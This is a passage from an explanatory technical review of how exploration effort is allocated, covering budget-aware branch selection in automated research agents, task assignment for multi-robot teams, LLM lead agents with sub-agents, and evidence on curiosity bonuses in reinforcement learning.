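*MadEvolve* (2026), which applies this approach to algorithms for cosmology, found the bandit more effective than fixed shares for each model. Small models were often good enough early on, while stronger ones were more useful for refining code that was already good. The size of the benefit is unclear, since Lange and colleagues call the bandit's advantage over an equal split significant in one place and slight in another.

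### How research agents divide their experiments

In automated research, a single probe can mean writing a program, training a model and analysing the results. The simplest systems follow one line of work. In AutoResearch, a widely copied design by Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits a training program, runs it, and keeps the change only if the result improves, so every experiment starts from the current best version. Most newer systems keep a tree of alternatives and must choose which branch to extend.

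Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeScientist*, make this decision depend on the remaining budget. Their system follows a branch with a probability proportional to

(average score of the branch)^α, where α = 1 / (share of the budget left)

up to a maximum α of 10. Suppose two branches have averaged 0.6 and 0.5. At the start, the system chooses the better one 55 per cent of the time. With half the budget left this rises to 59 per cent, and with a tenth left, when there is little time to use a discovery, to 86 per cent.

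On 12 tasks that required an agent to rediscover known findings about AI, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 on a scale from 0 to 1, 10.3 per cent higher than AutoResearch's 0.702, with 50.6 per cent fewer experiments. Both systems had the same limit on language-model text, including planning, so the reduction was in experiments, not text.

The gain in quality is less certain than the saving. Each system ran each task only once, and the averages are 0.753 and 0.727 without the task with the largest difference. In a repeat on six programming tasks, with a smaller model and three runs each, both systems scored 0.436, but PrimeScientist needed 24 per cent fewer experiments.

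Yu and colleagues also kept the rest of the system fixed and changed only the rule for choosing branches. UCT, in the table below, applies UCB1 at each fork of a tree.

| Rule for choosing a branch | GPT-5, eight tasks | GPT-5-mini, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate more as the budget runs out | 0.598 | 0.537 |
| Always or nearly always take the best branch | 0.563 | 0.507 |
| UCT | 0.551 | not tested |
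| Constant α of 3 | not tested | 0.452 |
| Random | 0.546 | 0.502 |

The adaptive rule ranked first both times. But a constant α of 3, which falls between choosing at random and almost always choosing the best branch, did worse than either extreme. Unless an intermediate α is somehow harmful, chance alone can produce differences of 0.05 in these tests, which is as large as most of the gaps in the table.

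Other systems widen their search over time, whereas PrimeScientist narrows it. *AutoSR* (2026), which looks for formulas that fit data, allows each point in its search tree more branches as results accumulate, so that early branching can't use up the budget. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) follows a single line of work but interrupts it twice, after 33 and 66 per cent of the budget. Each time, four new branches start from the current work with an empty conversation history and about 6 per cent of the budget each, and only the best one continues. This gives the search a chance to escape from a poor idea, but the eight branches together use almost half the budget.

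A system must also choose between refining an existing answer and starting a new one. In *Wider or Deeper?*, Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) make this choice with *Thompson sampling*. The system estimates a range of likely scores for each option, including a new answer, draws one score at random from each range, and takes the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide range, so it is sometimes chosen. On programming-contest problems, this method beat both always starting a new answer and searching a tree with a fixed number of branches. With the model DeepSeek-V3, however, the methods performed about equally until the system had made more than 64 calls to the model.

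ShinkaEvolve reaches a similar balance by dividing a program's weight by one plus the number of offspring it has produced. A top program with a quality weight of 0.9 and nine offspring counts for 0.09, slightly less than the 0.1 for an average program with a weight of 0.5 and four offspring. In a test on packing circles into a square, always improving the best program worked well at first but soon stalled, while choosing programs by weight kept producing better results.

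An agent must also decide how accurately to measure each candidate. *RoboPhD* (2026) examines searches with a budget of 1,500 evaluations. Scoring each candidate on 100 examples instead of 200 let the search try about 13 candidates instead of about seven. The final result was better in all eight comparisons, even though the smaller set makes each score about 40 per cent noisier. Using even fewer examples will eventually stop helping, because with very few the search will select candidates that were merely lucky.

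### Judging slow starters by more than their score

All these rules rank branches by score, but a score can be low because the idea is bad or because the agent carried it out badly. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (Juneja, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the code and training records behind each result before choosing where to continue.

One task was to classify patterns of brain activity. A network that treated the recordings as images reached an error of 0.557, while two variations on it had higher errors of 0.702 and 0.565. AIRA, a tree search guided by scores, then switched to a different approach, which produced errors of 4.08 and 9.43. The model in ARTS detected from the records that the two variations had still been improving when their training ended, so it continued with that approach and reduced the error to 0.467.

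On 22 machine-learning tasks, with eight hours for each, ARTS scored 15.3 per cent higher than the best competing method and came first on 16. Juneja and colleagues also classified 111 steps by hand and found that 45 per cent of those in ARTS opened a new line of work, compared with 3 per cent in AIRA.

Reading the records helps only if the model reading them is good at it. ARTS used OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to choose branches. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B chose them instead, with no extra training, ARTS did worse than AIRA on all three tasks that involved learning to play a game or control a car. Some of the 15.3 per cent may therefore come from o3 rather than the method.

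### Stopping before the budget runs out

ARTS, *AutoSR* and *AgonAlpha* all keep searching until their budget runs out, which can be wasteful. Juneja and colleagues compared four methods on a task about detecting abusive comments. All four finished with the same score, 0.980, and probably had little left to gain well before the eight-hour limit.

An agent could apply Weitzman's idea by using its recent experiments to estimate how likely the next one is to beat the best result and by how much, then comparing that gain with the resources the experiment would use. But recent experiments only show how much the current approach can still improve. On one of PrimeScientist's tasks, AutoResearch levelled off at about 0.73, while PrimeScientist reached about 0.89 with the same budget. An agent that stopped at the plateau would have missed the better result, so it makes sense to try a different branch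 before giving up. Yu and colleagues mention a system, AdaptiveSearch, that makes this switch once, refining a single line until progress stalls and then spreading out over several.

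## When there are several scouts, which one should go where?

After a rule divides probes among objectives, each probe still has to be assigned to a scout. The choice matters because a robot beside a doorway can look through it with much less travel than one at the far end of the building. The scouts also affect each other's results, since two robots that scan the same room learn little more than one would.

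### The waste in going to the nearest frontier

In the simplest team, the robots share a map and each one drives to its nearest frontier. Robots often start side by side, so they tend to pick the same frontier.

*Coordinated Multi-Robot Exploration* (Burgard, Moors and colleagues, 2005) describes two real robots exploring a corridor and two rooms without coordinating their targets. The first room's narrow doorway made it harder to enter than the corridor, so both robots drove down the corridor. The faster one entered the room at the far end. The slower one turned back towards the first room, but its teammate had already reached that room from the other side and finished exploring it. The slower robot contributed nothing, and the job took 49 seconds. When the robots coordinated their targets, each took one room and they finished in 35 seconds. Each time comes from a single run, so the two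 don't show how much time coordination usually saves.

The obvious remedy is to stop two robots from choosing the same place. The team could find the cheapest pairing of a robot with a frontier, fix it, and then repeat this with the robots and frontiers that remain. Suppose the travel costs, in minutes, are as follows:

| | Frontier A | Frontier B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot R1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot R2 | 3 | 9 |

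The shortest trip is R1 to A, at 2 minutes. That leaves R2 with B, which takes 9 minutes, for a total of 11. Sending R1 to B and R2 to A reduces the total to 6 minutes, because R1 travels one minute longer but R2 saves six.

Minimising the total travel time is not always best, because the robots move at the same time. A plan with trips of 1 and 9 minutes has the same total as one with two trips of 5 minutes, but its last robot arrives after 9 minutes instead of 5. Burgard and colleagues suggest minimising the sum of the squared travel times, which is 82 for the first plan and 50 for the second.

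### Lowering the value of what a teammate will see

Two robots can also duplicate work when their targets are different but close together. To address this, Burgard and colleagues recommend a coordination rule that gives every frontier cell a utility and lowers it when a robot is about to see the area around that cell.

1. The program sets the utility of every frontier cell to 1 and calculates each robot's travel cost to each cell.
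2. It chooses the robot and cell with the highest value of utility − β × travel cost, where β sets how much travel matters.
3. It lowers the utility of the cells that this robot will probably see from its target.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until every robot has a target.

For a cell at distance d from the chosen target, the reduction is

reduction = 1 − d / (sensor range)

or zero if the cell is out of range or behind a wall. With a range of 5 metres, a cell 2 metres from the target loses 0.6 of its utility and one 4 metres away loses 0.2. A cell in the next room loses nothing, however close it is.

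In the example with R1 and R2, let β be 0.1 and suppose a wall separates A from B. Pairing R1 with A gives the highest score, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The utility of A then drops to zero, so R2 scores −0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, and goes to B. The robots split up, but the total cost is still 11. Discounting prevents duplicated work but doesn't guarantee the lowest total cost.

If β were 1, R2 would score A at −3 and B at −8, and would follow R1 to A. A large β therefore cancels the coordination, and a β near zero sends robots on needlessly long trips. Burgard and colleagues found that, in their units, any β between 0.01 and 50 gave nearly the same exploration time.

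They also ran simulations in three types of building with teams of up to 20 robots, repeating each combination of building, team size and method 45 times. The rule was significantly faster than sending each robot to its nearest frontier. They then compared it with a random search for the best joint assignment, using squared costs. The search was usually slightly better, but not significantly so, and it took much more computation. The number of possible joint assignments grows quickly, from 30,240 with five robots and 10 frontiers to about 670 billion with 10 robots and 20 frontiers.

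*CoRelNav* (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a newer system for teams searching for objects, reduces this number by first making a short list of frontiers for each robot. It then scores assignments for the whole team, partly by the combined unknown area the robots would see. If two nearby frontiers would each reveal 100 cells but share 80 of them, the pair counts for 120. Two distant frontiers that reveal 70 cells each count for 140, so the system prefers them if the other terms in the score are equal. It also keeps the current assignment unless a new one is better by a set margin, which stops the robots from turning back and forth between targets.

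### The Hungarian method

The *Hungarian method*, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the assignment with the lowest total cost without checking every joint assignment. It relies on the fact that a complete assignment uses exactly one number from each row of the cost table. Subtracting the same amount from every number in a row therefore lowers the total cost of every complete assignment equally, so the best assignment doesn't change. The same is true of columns.

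For R1 and R2, the method works as follows:

1. It subtracts the smallest number in each row. R1's costs of 2 and 3 become 0 and 1, and R2's costs of 3 and 9 become 0 and 6.
2. It subtracts the smallest number in each column. Column A already contains a zero. In column B the smallest number is 1, so R1's entry becomes 0 and R2's becomes 5.
3. It looks for a set of zeros with one in each row and each column. R2 has a zero only at A, so R1 must take B.

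This is the assignment with a total of 6. In larger tables, the first two steps may not produce enough zeros, so the method keeps subtracting until there are enough. The work grows roughly with the cube of the table's size, far more slowly than the number of joint assignments.

The assignment with the lowest total for the current frontiers may be a poor plan for the whole building, because the robots will discover new frontiers on the way. In *Comparison of Task-Allocation Algorithms in Frontier-Based Multi-robot Exploration*, Faigl, Simonin and Charpillet (2015) compared five rules in 92,880 simulated trials, using four environments and teams of three, five or seven robots. The Hungarian method and the closest-pair-first rule performed about equally well overall.

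The fastest rule divided the frontiers into one group per robot and planned a round trip through each group, but its advantage depended on how often the robots updated their plans. In the two cases that Faigl and colleagues examined in detail, when the round-trip rule reassigned robots only after one reached its target, it was slower than every rule that reassigned them as soon as a target stopped being a frontier. Reassigning every seven steps worked almost as well as reassigning immediately. A team with a simple rule may therefore gain more from updating its plan often than from switching to a better rule.

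Burgard and colleagues found that round trips helped when there were few robots and many frontiers. In larger teams, however, the robot that discovered a new frontier was often the best placed to explore it, so some robots accumulated long lists of targets while others had little to do.

### Auctions

In an auction, each robot calculates its own travel times and bids for places to explore. The simplest kind offers one place at a time and gives it to the best bidder. This kind does not solve the problem with R1 and R2. If the auction starts with A, R1 wins because it can get there in 2 minutes, and R2 is left with B.

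An auction can find the better assignment if prices can rise. While both robots bid for A, its price goes up. R1 needs only one minute more to reach B than A, so it switches to B once the price of A is more than one minute higher than the price of B. R2 would need six minutes more, so it keeps bidding for A and gets it. However, the robots may have to exchange many rounds of bids.

| Method | Information needed | Total cost for R1 and R2 |
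|---|---|---|
| Cheapest pair first | Can work with local information | 11 |
| Hungarian method | All travel costs in one place | 6 |
| Auction of one place at a time, starting with A | One bid per robot for each place | 11 |
| Auction with rising prices | Repeated bids for contested places | 6 |

To assign 10 robots to 50 frontiers with the Hungarian method, a central computer needs 500 travel estimates, one for each pair of robot and frontier. An auction needs 55 bids (10 + 9 + … + 1) if it assigns one robot per round and each unassigned robot announces only its best bid. But the robots must already agree on which frontiers are available, and keeping their maps up to date can require far more data than the bids.

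For small teams, communication is a bigger obstacle than computation. In *Semantic Area Graph Reasoning for Multi-Robot Language-Guided Search*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.03 seconds per decision for the Hungarian method in a test with three robots.

All these methods can send robots into traffic jams, because they usually judge a trip by its length. *VORL-EXPLORE* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared three standard ways of assigning frontiers in simulated grids with moving obstacles, over 100 runs. Auctions did best, but the improvements tailed off as the teams grew, because robots heading for neighbouring frontiers blocked each other in narrow passages.

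One system estimates how reliably each robot can move through its surroundings, based on signs such as nearby teammates and a recent lack of progress. When the estimate is low, distance and crowding count more heavily against a frontier. In its developers' simulation, the largest team needed an exploration length of 25.4 with this system, compared with 42.2 with an auction. All the methods used the same software to steer the robots, so the difference comes from the choice of targets. But the simulation assumed that every robot always had the same up-to-date map.

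### When robots lose contact

Real robots lose radio contact behind walls and over long distances. Burgard and colleagues let each group of robots that can still communicate apply the coordination rule on its own. A robot that loses contact stores where its teammates were last heading and avoids those places. In simulations with up to five robots, a radio range of about 30 per cent of the building's diameter was enough for the robots to perform as well as with unlimited communication. With almost no range, coordination hardly helped.

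Robots that meet again also have to merge their maps without counting the same evidence twice. If two robots share a map, separate and later simply add their new versions together, they become too confident in what the original map showed. Burgard and colleagues' robots avoid this by exchanging only sensor readings that the other robot has not yet received.

A team of robots can rely on chance meetings, but robots that rarely meet may explore the same area. The team can instead fix times and places to meet, but then robots may have to travel back a long way. *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2026) proposes a compromise called MACE.

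In MACE, robots that are in contact first merge their maps and group the frontiers into regions. Wurm, Stachniss and Burgard had also sent robots to segments such as rooms, instead of only to frontiers, in the earlier *Coordinated Multi-Robot Exploration using a Segmentation of the Environment*. MACE assigns its regions by auction. A robot bids higher for a region that is close, would reveal a lot of unknown space and is far from regions that teammates have claimed. The highest bidder gets its region, and the remaining robots recalculate their bids before the next round. One robot does the calculation and broadcasts the results.

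Each pair of robots also agrees on a time to talk and a set of points from which they could communicate. As the time approaches, each robot looks for a route that passes through useful frontiers and ends at one of these points. If it finds a route it can complete in time, it sets off. Otherwise it keeps exploring and tries again at the next agreed time. After many missed meetings, the robots have to attend one no matter what.

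Rossano and colleagues tested MACE with three simulated robots on four maps, from a maze 250 metres across to a neighbourhood of 600 by 500 metres, with 20 starting points on each. They report up to 23 per cent less exploration time than existing strategies. The average gain over chance meetings was much smaller:

| Map | Less time than with chance meetings |
|---|---|
| Small maze | 3.1% |
| Tunnels | 1.9% |
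| Tunnels with extra connections | 10.3% |
| Urban neighbourhood | 8.9% |

In the small maze, the robots were never far apart, and in the original tunnels they had to pass through the same few junctions, so they often met anyway. Trials ended only when every robot had at least 99 per cent of the map, which also favoured communication. The simulated robots always knew their exact positions, unlike real robots in tunnels.

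The Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested robot teams in real underground spaces. In the final in September 2021, each team had one human supervisor and an hour to find 40 objects and determine their positions. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 points, and CERBERUS won on a tie-break. The competition showed that robot teams can search underground spaces despite unreliable radio. It is weak evidence about which way of assigning robots is best, because the teams also differed in their robots, sensors, radios and supervisors.

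### Soft groups of frontiers

If a program groups frontiers into regions and puts each frontier in exactly one region, two neighbouring frontiers near a border can end up in different regions and attract different robots. Many programs must also be given the number of regions in advance, although the number of frontiers keeps changing.

Devassy, Basiri and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Enhancing Multi-Robot Exploration Using Probabilistic Frontier Prioritization with Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixtures*. A Gaussian mixture describes each group as a cloud that is densest in the middle, so a frontier can belong partly to several groups. The Dirichlet process is a statistical method that lets the data determine how many groups there are. Each drone finds the group that fits its own position best and then ranks possible viewpoints by

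priority = share of expected information × closeness to the drone's group

Suppose one viewpoint offers 30 per cent of the expected information and has a closeness of 0.2, while another offers 20 per cent and has a closeness of 0.5. Multiplying these gives priorities of 0.06 and 0.10, so the drone prefers the second. The first remains an option, which it would not be if it belonged entirely to another group.

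Devassy and colleagues added this ranking to two existing exploration systems, FAME and FroShe. They tested both in four simulated forests of 50 by 50 metres with teams of 1 to 10 drones, running each combination of system, forest and team size ten times. Exploration time fell by an average of 14 per cent for FAME and 10 per cent for FroShe. It fell in all but one of the 48 combinations. FroShe with ten drones in the sparsest forest took about 4 per cent longer.

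Better division of labour can't explain all of this gain, because FAME also became 5 to 8 per cent faster with a single drone. A more direct test compared soft groups with the same number of hard ones in teams of two drones. Soft groups cut the time by 22.5 to 32 per cent, depending on the environment. According to Devassy and colleagues, the difference is greatest near the end of exploration, when few frontiers are left and, with hard groups, several drones go to the same ones.

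They also flew two real drones in a space of 18 by 36 metres. In three trials, the drones covered 95 per cent of the space in 77, 83 and 85 seconds without noticeably overlapping paths. This shows that the system works with real sensors and imperfect maps. However, the trials didn't include flights using the original method, so they can't show that the new ranking made the drones faster.

### A mapper, a broker and curious explorers

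In most of these systems, a program finds the frontiers on a shared map and then assigns them. Macedo (2020), in *Forms of Distributed Curiosity in the Collaborative Exploration of Unknown Environments*, instead lets the scouts propose where to go. The design has three kinds of agent:

- *Explorers* analyse their surroundings and pick out interesting places. Their curiosity depends on novelty and on how much a place would reduce their uncertainty.
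- A *mapper* merges the explorers' maps and sends the combined map back to all of them.
- A *broker* receives the explorers' suggestions and assigns each explorer its next move.

The team needs the broker because curiosity alone does not prevent duplication. If two explorers see the same unfamiliar machine, both will suggest it, and both would go there if they chose for themselves. The broker can send one to the machine and the other to its second choice. After the first visit, the mapper makes the machine familiar to the whole team, so the other explorers should no longer find it novel.

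This arrangement lets an explorer report things that are not frontiers on the map, such as a door that might open, but it makes the team depend on two central agents. If an explorer loses contact with the broker, it has to choose its own next move. If the explorers use different scales for curiosity, the broker may favour the one that gives the highest scores, even when its discoveries are no more useful.

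### A language model as the broker

Wang and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4o, to coordinate robots searching for objects in unfamiliar homes. A program converts the robots' map into a short text that lists the rooms, the links between them, and the frontiers and robots in each. The model uses this text to assign every robot to a room. If several robots share a room, the Hungarian method divides the frontiers there among them. Choosing a room benefits from general knowledge, such as where people keep jackets, so the language model does that, and ordinary software handles the distances.

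The tests covered 100 simulated scenarios in ten apartments. The table gives the average number of steps, compared with the best of three other methods in each case.

| Apartment | Robots | Mapping everything: language model | Mapping everything: best other method | Finding an object: language model | Finding an object: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 501 | 474 | 179 | 197 |
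| Medium | 3 | 560 | 517 | 190 | 224 |
| Large | 4 | 826 | 739 | 228 | 281 |

The language model was slower at plain mapping in every size of apartment, but found objects faster. Much of this advantage may come from being told which type of room the object was in, a hint the other methods could not use. When Wang and colleagues withheld the hint, the model's searches took 16 per cent longer. They did not test a simple rule that sends robots to matching rooms first, so it is unclear how much the model's reasoning adds.

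Searches took 13 per cent longer when the model lacked a short summary of its previous plan. Each decision took about 2.5 seconds, which is acceptable if robots spend much longer driving between decisions.

### Lead agents and sub-agents

A language model can also divide a question among software scouts. A *lead agent* breaks the question into parts and gives each to a *sub-agent*, usually another copy of a language model with its own instructions and conversation history. The sub-agents work in parallel, and the lead agent combines their findings and decides whether to send out more sub-agents. This differs from independent parallel runs, in which every agent attempts the whole task. A software scout can also be a small network that explores on behalf of a language model.

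Software scouts read rather than travel, and their reading is measured in *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model processes. Suppose three questions about the billing program require the same 24,000 tokens of background code, plus another 16,000 tokens of code specific to each question. One agent can answer all three after reading 72,000 tokens. Three sub-agents working in parallel read 40,000 each, or 120,000 in total. They use 67 per cent more tokens but finish in a little over half the time, if most of that time is spent reading.

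A sub-agent that has already read the payment code can answer another question about payments with less work than a new one. What a sub-agent has read therefore matters for assignment in the same way as a robot's position. A lead agent that starts a new sub-agent for every question loses this advantage, although a fresh start can help if the old conversation is long or contains a mistake.

In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a research system of this kind in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. Claude Opus 4 led the research, and the sub-agents used the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times as many for a single agent.

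The team therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from dividing the work. Anthropic reported that the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. A fairer comparison would give the single agent as many tokens as the team. All these figures come from Anthropic.

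Early versions of the system also duplicated work. When the lead agent gave only a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the 2021 crisis in car chips while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. In response, Anthropic had the lead agent give each sub-agent an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Anthropic also told the lead agent how much effort to spend on different kinds of question, because early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query. The guidance was to use one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison and more than ten for complex research.

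Clear limits help keep sub-agents from duplicating each other's work, as utility discounting does for robots, but a lead agent has no sensor range to calculate overlap from. Two questions can look unrelated and still depend on the same files. In the billing program, "How does a refund work?" and "Why do some invoices show the wrong tax?" might both lead to one function that calculates totals. The lead agent can discover this if the sub-agents report which files they have opened. If two of them have opened ten files each and eight are the same, it can give both questions to one sub-agent and send the other to code that none of them has read.

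## Does rewarding curiosity make agents better at their tasks?

An agent can explore well and still do its task badly, because exploring takes time and the task may not need it. Most of the evidence on whether curiosity is worth the time comes from video games, where the score measures how well the agent does its task.

### Agents trained on curiosity alone

In the 2018 study that put a television in a maze, Burda and colleagues also tested what agents learn without a task. They used 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.* and a simulated walking robot. In most of these tests, the agent's only reward was its own prediction error. The researchers recorded the game score but did not give it to the agent.

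They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. An agent that earns one point for every step it stays alive will score well without curiosity. With the signal hidden, losing the last life returned the agent to the start. The agent could already predict the start well, so going back earned it little curiosity reward, and it learned to stay alive.

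Curious agents that used features from an inverse model scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. Random play is easy to beat, but some agents did much better. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that learned from 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Skills from the first level also helped curious agents explore the second, though they transferred less well to a level with night-time colours.

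Burda and colleagues suggest that games suit curious agents because designers lead players from one new thing to the next and reward them on the way. In *Breakout*, every brick the ball removes makes the remaining pattern more complicated, so an agent that seeks unpredictable patterns also scores points. The files of a billing program are not arranged this way, so results from games may overstate how much curiosity helps elsewhere.

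Even in games, pursuing curiosity doesn't always lead to a higher score. In *Pong*, the curious agent kept the ball in play for longer and longer while its score levelled off, because it was seeking bounces rather than points. In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random play.

The nine-room maze shows more directly that curiosity can help with a task. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it, sometimes even with the television there.

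Burda and colleagues also added the bonus to the score in five Atari games where rewards are rare. They report an improvement in four, but write in their appendix that the differences were not large. In *Venture*, the average rose from 0 to 416 over three runs, with a standard error of 416, which is what one successful run and two zeros would produce. In *Private Eye*, the average fell from 5,020 to 3,037. The researchers had not tuned the weight of the bonus.

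### Success on one game did not carry over

Much of the case for curiosity bonuses came from *Montezuma's Revenge*. To earn the first reward, a key, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then a platform, climb down again, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that an ε-greedy agent still scored 0 after 200 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues found that an agent saw 15 rooms with their pseudo-count bonus and only two without it.

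Comparing such results across papers is difficult because researchers used different learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) therefore trained every agent with the same algorithm, Rainbow, for 200 million frames. They compared ε-greedy exploration with bonuses based on pseudo-counts, the intrinsic curiosity module and random network distillation (RND). They tuned each bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge* and then used the same settings in other games.

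The bonuses clearly helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the ε-greedy agent did poorly and agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points. The best agent reached about 5,000 with pseudo-counts, the oldest of the three bonuses. However, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy on five of six games that researchers regard as hard to explore, and ε-greedy scored much higher on *Gravitar*. On easy games, pseudo-counts mostly lowered the score, and the other two bonuses matched ε-greedy.

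Ali Taïga and colleagues note that these games got their reputation because an older learning algorithm failed at them. A stronger algorithm can learn more from the few rewards it finds by chance, so some of the progress that researchers had credited to bonuses may have come from better learning. Tuning may also have affected the results, since a bonus weight that suits *Montezuma's Revenge* may be too high for a game with frequent rewards.

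The comparison put RND at some disadvantage because Ali Taïga and colleagues used only its bonus and left out other techniques that had been important to its original score. They found that bonuses rarely helped within 200 million frames, but a bonus could still help later in training. They also note that some researchers were already training agents about ten times longer.

### How a lasting bonus competes with the task

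The larger the weight β on the bonus, the more curiosity competes with the task. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an empty room of 15 × 15 squares, where the agent and a coin start in random places. Taking the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps.

Suppose the coin is ten steps away and the agent also earns β for every square it enters for the first time in that attempt. Without discounting, its total reward is:

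| β | Going straight to the coin | Visiting 200 new squares and avoiding the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

With β at 0.01, wandering gives the agent more total reward than going straight to the coin. More training doesn't solve this, because the bonus is episodic and so never fades. The conflict would disappear if the attempt continued after the agent took the coin, because the agent could then take the coin first and explore afterwards.

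One remedy is to reduce the weight over time. Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *RLeXplore*, give a common schedule:

β at step t = β₀(1 − κ)^t

With κ at 0.00001, the weight halves about every 69,000 steps, and less than 0.005 per cent remains after a million. If the agent needs two million steps to reach its first reward, the bonus will have disappeared by then. A lifetime novelty bonus can also fade too early. The designer has to match the rate of fading to the speed of learning, which is difficult before the agent has been trained.

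The agent Never Give Up keeps its bonus but weights it differently across policies. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained one network to represent 32 policies, each with its own bonus weight β between 0 and 0.3. They report the score of the policy with β = 0, which is trained to maximize only the task reward. This policy still benefits from exploration because it shares the network with the other 31.

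In *Pong*, where scores run from −21 to 21, a version of the agent with a single, permanently curious policy averaged −9.4. The version with 32 policies averaged 19.6, compared with 14.6 for a human player.

Sharing a network can also hurt performance. On *Breakout*, the 32-policy agent averaged 533 points, compared with 838 for the same learning algorithm without curiosity. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect that learning about the bonus interfered with learning about the task.

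The task-only policy is not always the best, either. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the most curious policy scored higher. Getting more than about 16,000 points requires reaching the second level, which takes many moves that bring no immediate reward, and the task-only policy had trouble learning them.

### How Agent57 chose between policies

Agent57, released a month after Never Give Up in March 2020, separated the two rewards further. It has one network for future extrinsic reward and another for future intrinsic reward, and combines their estimates:

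value of an action = extrinsic value + β × intrinsic value

In the coin room, this made the task-only policy far less sensitive to the size of the bonus. In *Surround*, where winning a round leaves less time to visit new positions, the separate networks raised the score from the level of random play to nearly the maximum.

Never Give Up had also given all 32 policies equal time, although some games need much more exploration than others. Agent57 uses a bandit to choose among the policies, which differ in β and in how far ahead they look. For each episode, the program takes three steps:

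1. Half of the time, it picks a policy at random. Otherwise, it picks the one with the highest upper confidence bound, calculated from the last 160 episodes.
2. It plays the whole episode with that policy, apart from occasional random actions.
3. It records the game score as the policy's payoff, leaving out the curiosity bonus.

A curious policy therefore gets extra time only if it scores well in the game. Until the agent finds a reward, every policy has the same score, so they all get roughly the same number of turns. The 160-episode limit lets the program discard old results. In *Gravitar* and *Crazy Climber*, the best choice shifted during training from curious policies to more task-focused ones, while in *Hero* a curious policy generally remained the best.

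Agent57 was the first agent to beat the average human on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. Comparing it with the other agents in the table shows how much of this came from curiosity. Never Give Up and Agent57 both build on the R2D2 learning algorithm. Without curiosity, the bandit chooses only how far ahead the agent looks.

| Agent | Curiosity bonus | Bandit | Games above the average human |
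|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | No | No | 52 |
| R2D2 with a bandit | No | Yes | 54 |
| Never Give Up | Yes | No | 51 |
| Agent57 | Yes | Yes | 57 |

Adding curiosity without the bandit did not increase the number of games in which the agent beat humans. Agent57, which had both, beat humans in three more games than the agent with only the bandit, although its other improvements may account for part of that difference.

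Curiosity helped more with the games where agents scored worst than with the average score. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, R2D2 with a bandit, which has no curiosity reward, averaged 5,462, while Agent57, which has one, averaged 4,766. Curiosity therefore suits a designer who wants an agent that never fails completely, but one who wants the highest average might leave it out.

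Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human score on every game, or about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The last game it passed was *Skiing*, which was hard because it required planning far ahead, not because it required exploring. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) reduced the total to 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. They kept the curiosity bonus and the bandit but changed how the agent learns, for example by training all 32 policies on every episode. Curiosity therefore did not require most of the frames Agent57 used.

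### The same bonus in different programs

Yuan and colleagues built a library of eight curiosity bonuses for the same learning algorithm, PPO. They compared their versions with results from earlier programs on DoorKey, a small game where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A score near 1 means the agent almost always succeeds quickly. RIDE, one of the bonuses in the table, rewards actions that change the agent's surroundings a lot.

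| Bonus | 8 × 8 grid, earlier program | 8 × 8 grid, Yuan and colleagues | 16 × 16 grid, earlier program | 16 × 16 grid, Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| RND | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic curiosity module | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| RIDE | not listed | not listed | 0.25 | 0.12 |

On the small grid, RND looks useless in one program and nearly solves the game in the other. Part of the difference comes from the learning algorithm, since the agent without a bonus improved too. On the large grid, RIDE did better than no bonus in the earlier program but worse in the new one.

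Details that papers often mention only briefly can determine the result. In *Super Mario Bros.*, RND achieved nothing when Yuan and colleagues divided the brightness of each pixel by 255, but it worked when they adjusted the image using the average and spread of earlier images. Fixed rules are hard to find, however. Yuan and colleagues report that nearly all the bonuses failed unless the program also rescaled the bonus, but in their own list of best settings, RND's bonus is unscaled in both test games.

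How an agent combines the task reward with the curiosity reward also affects its performance. In one fixed maze with a reward only at the goal, the agent without curiosity scored 0. Some agents that learned from the sum of the two rewards occasionally reached the goal. Agents that estimated the two rewards separately, as Agent57 does, performed much better.

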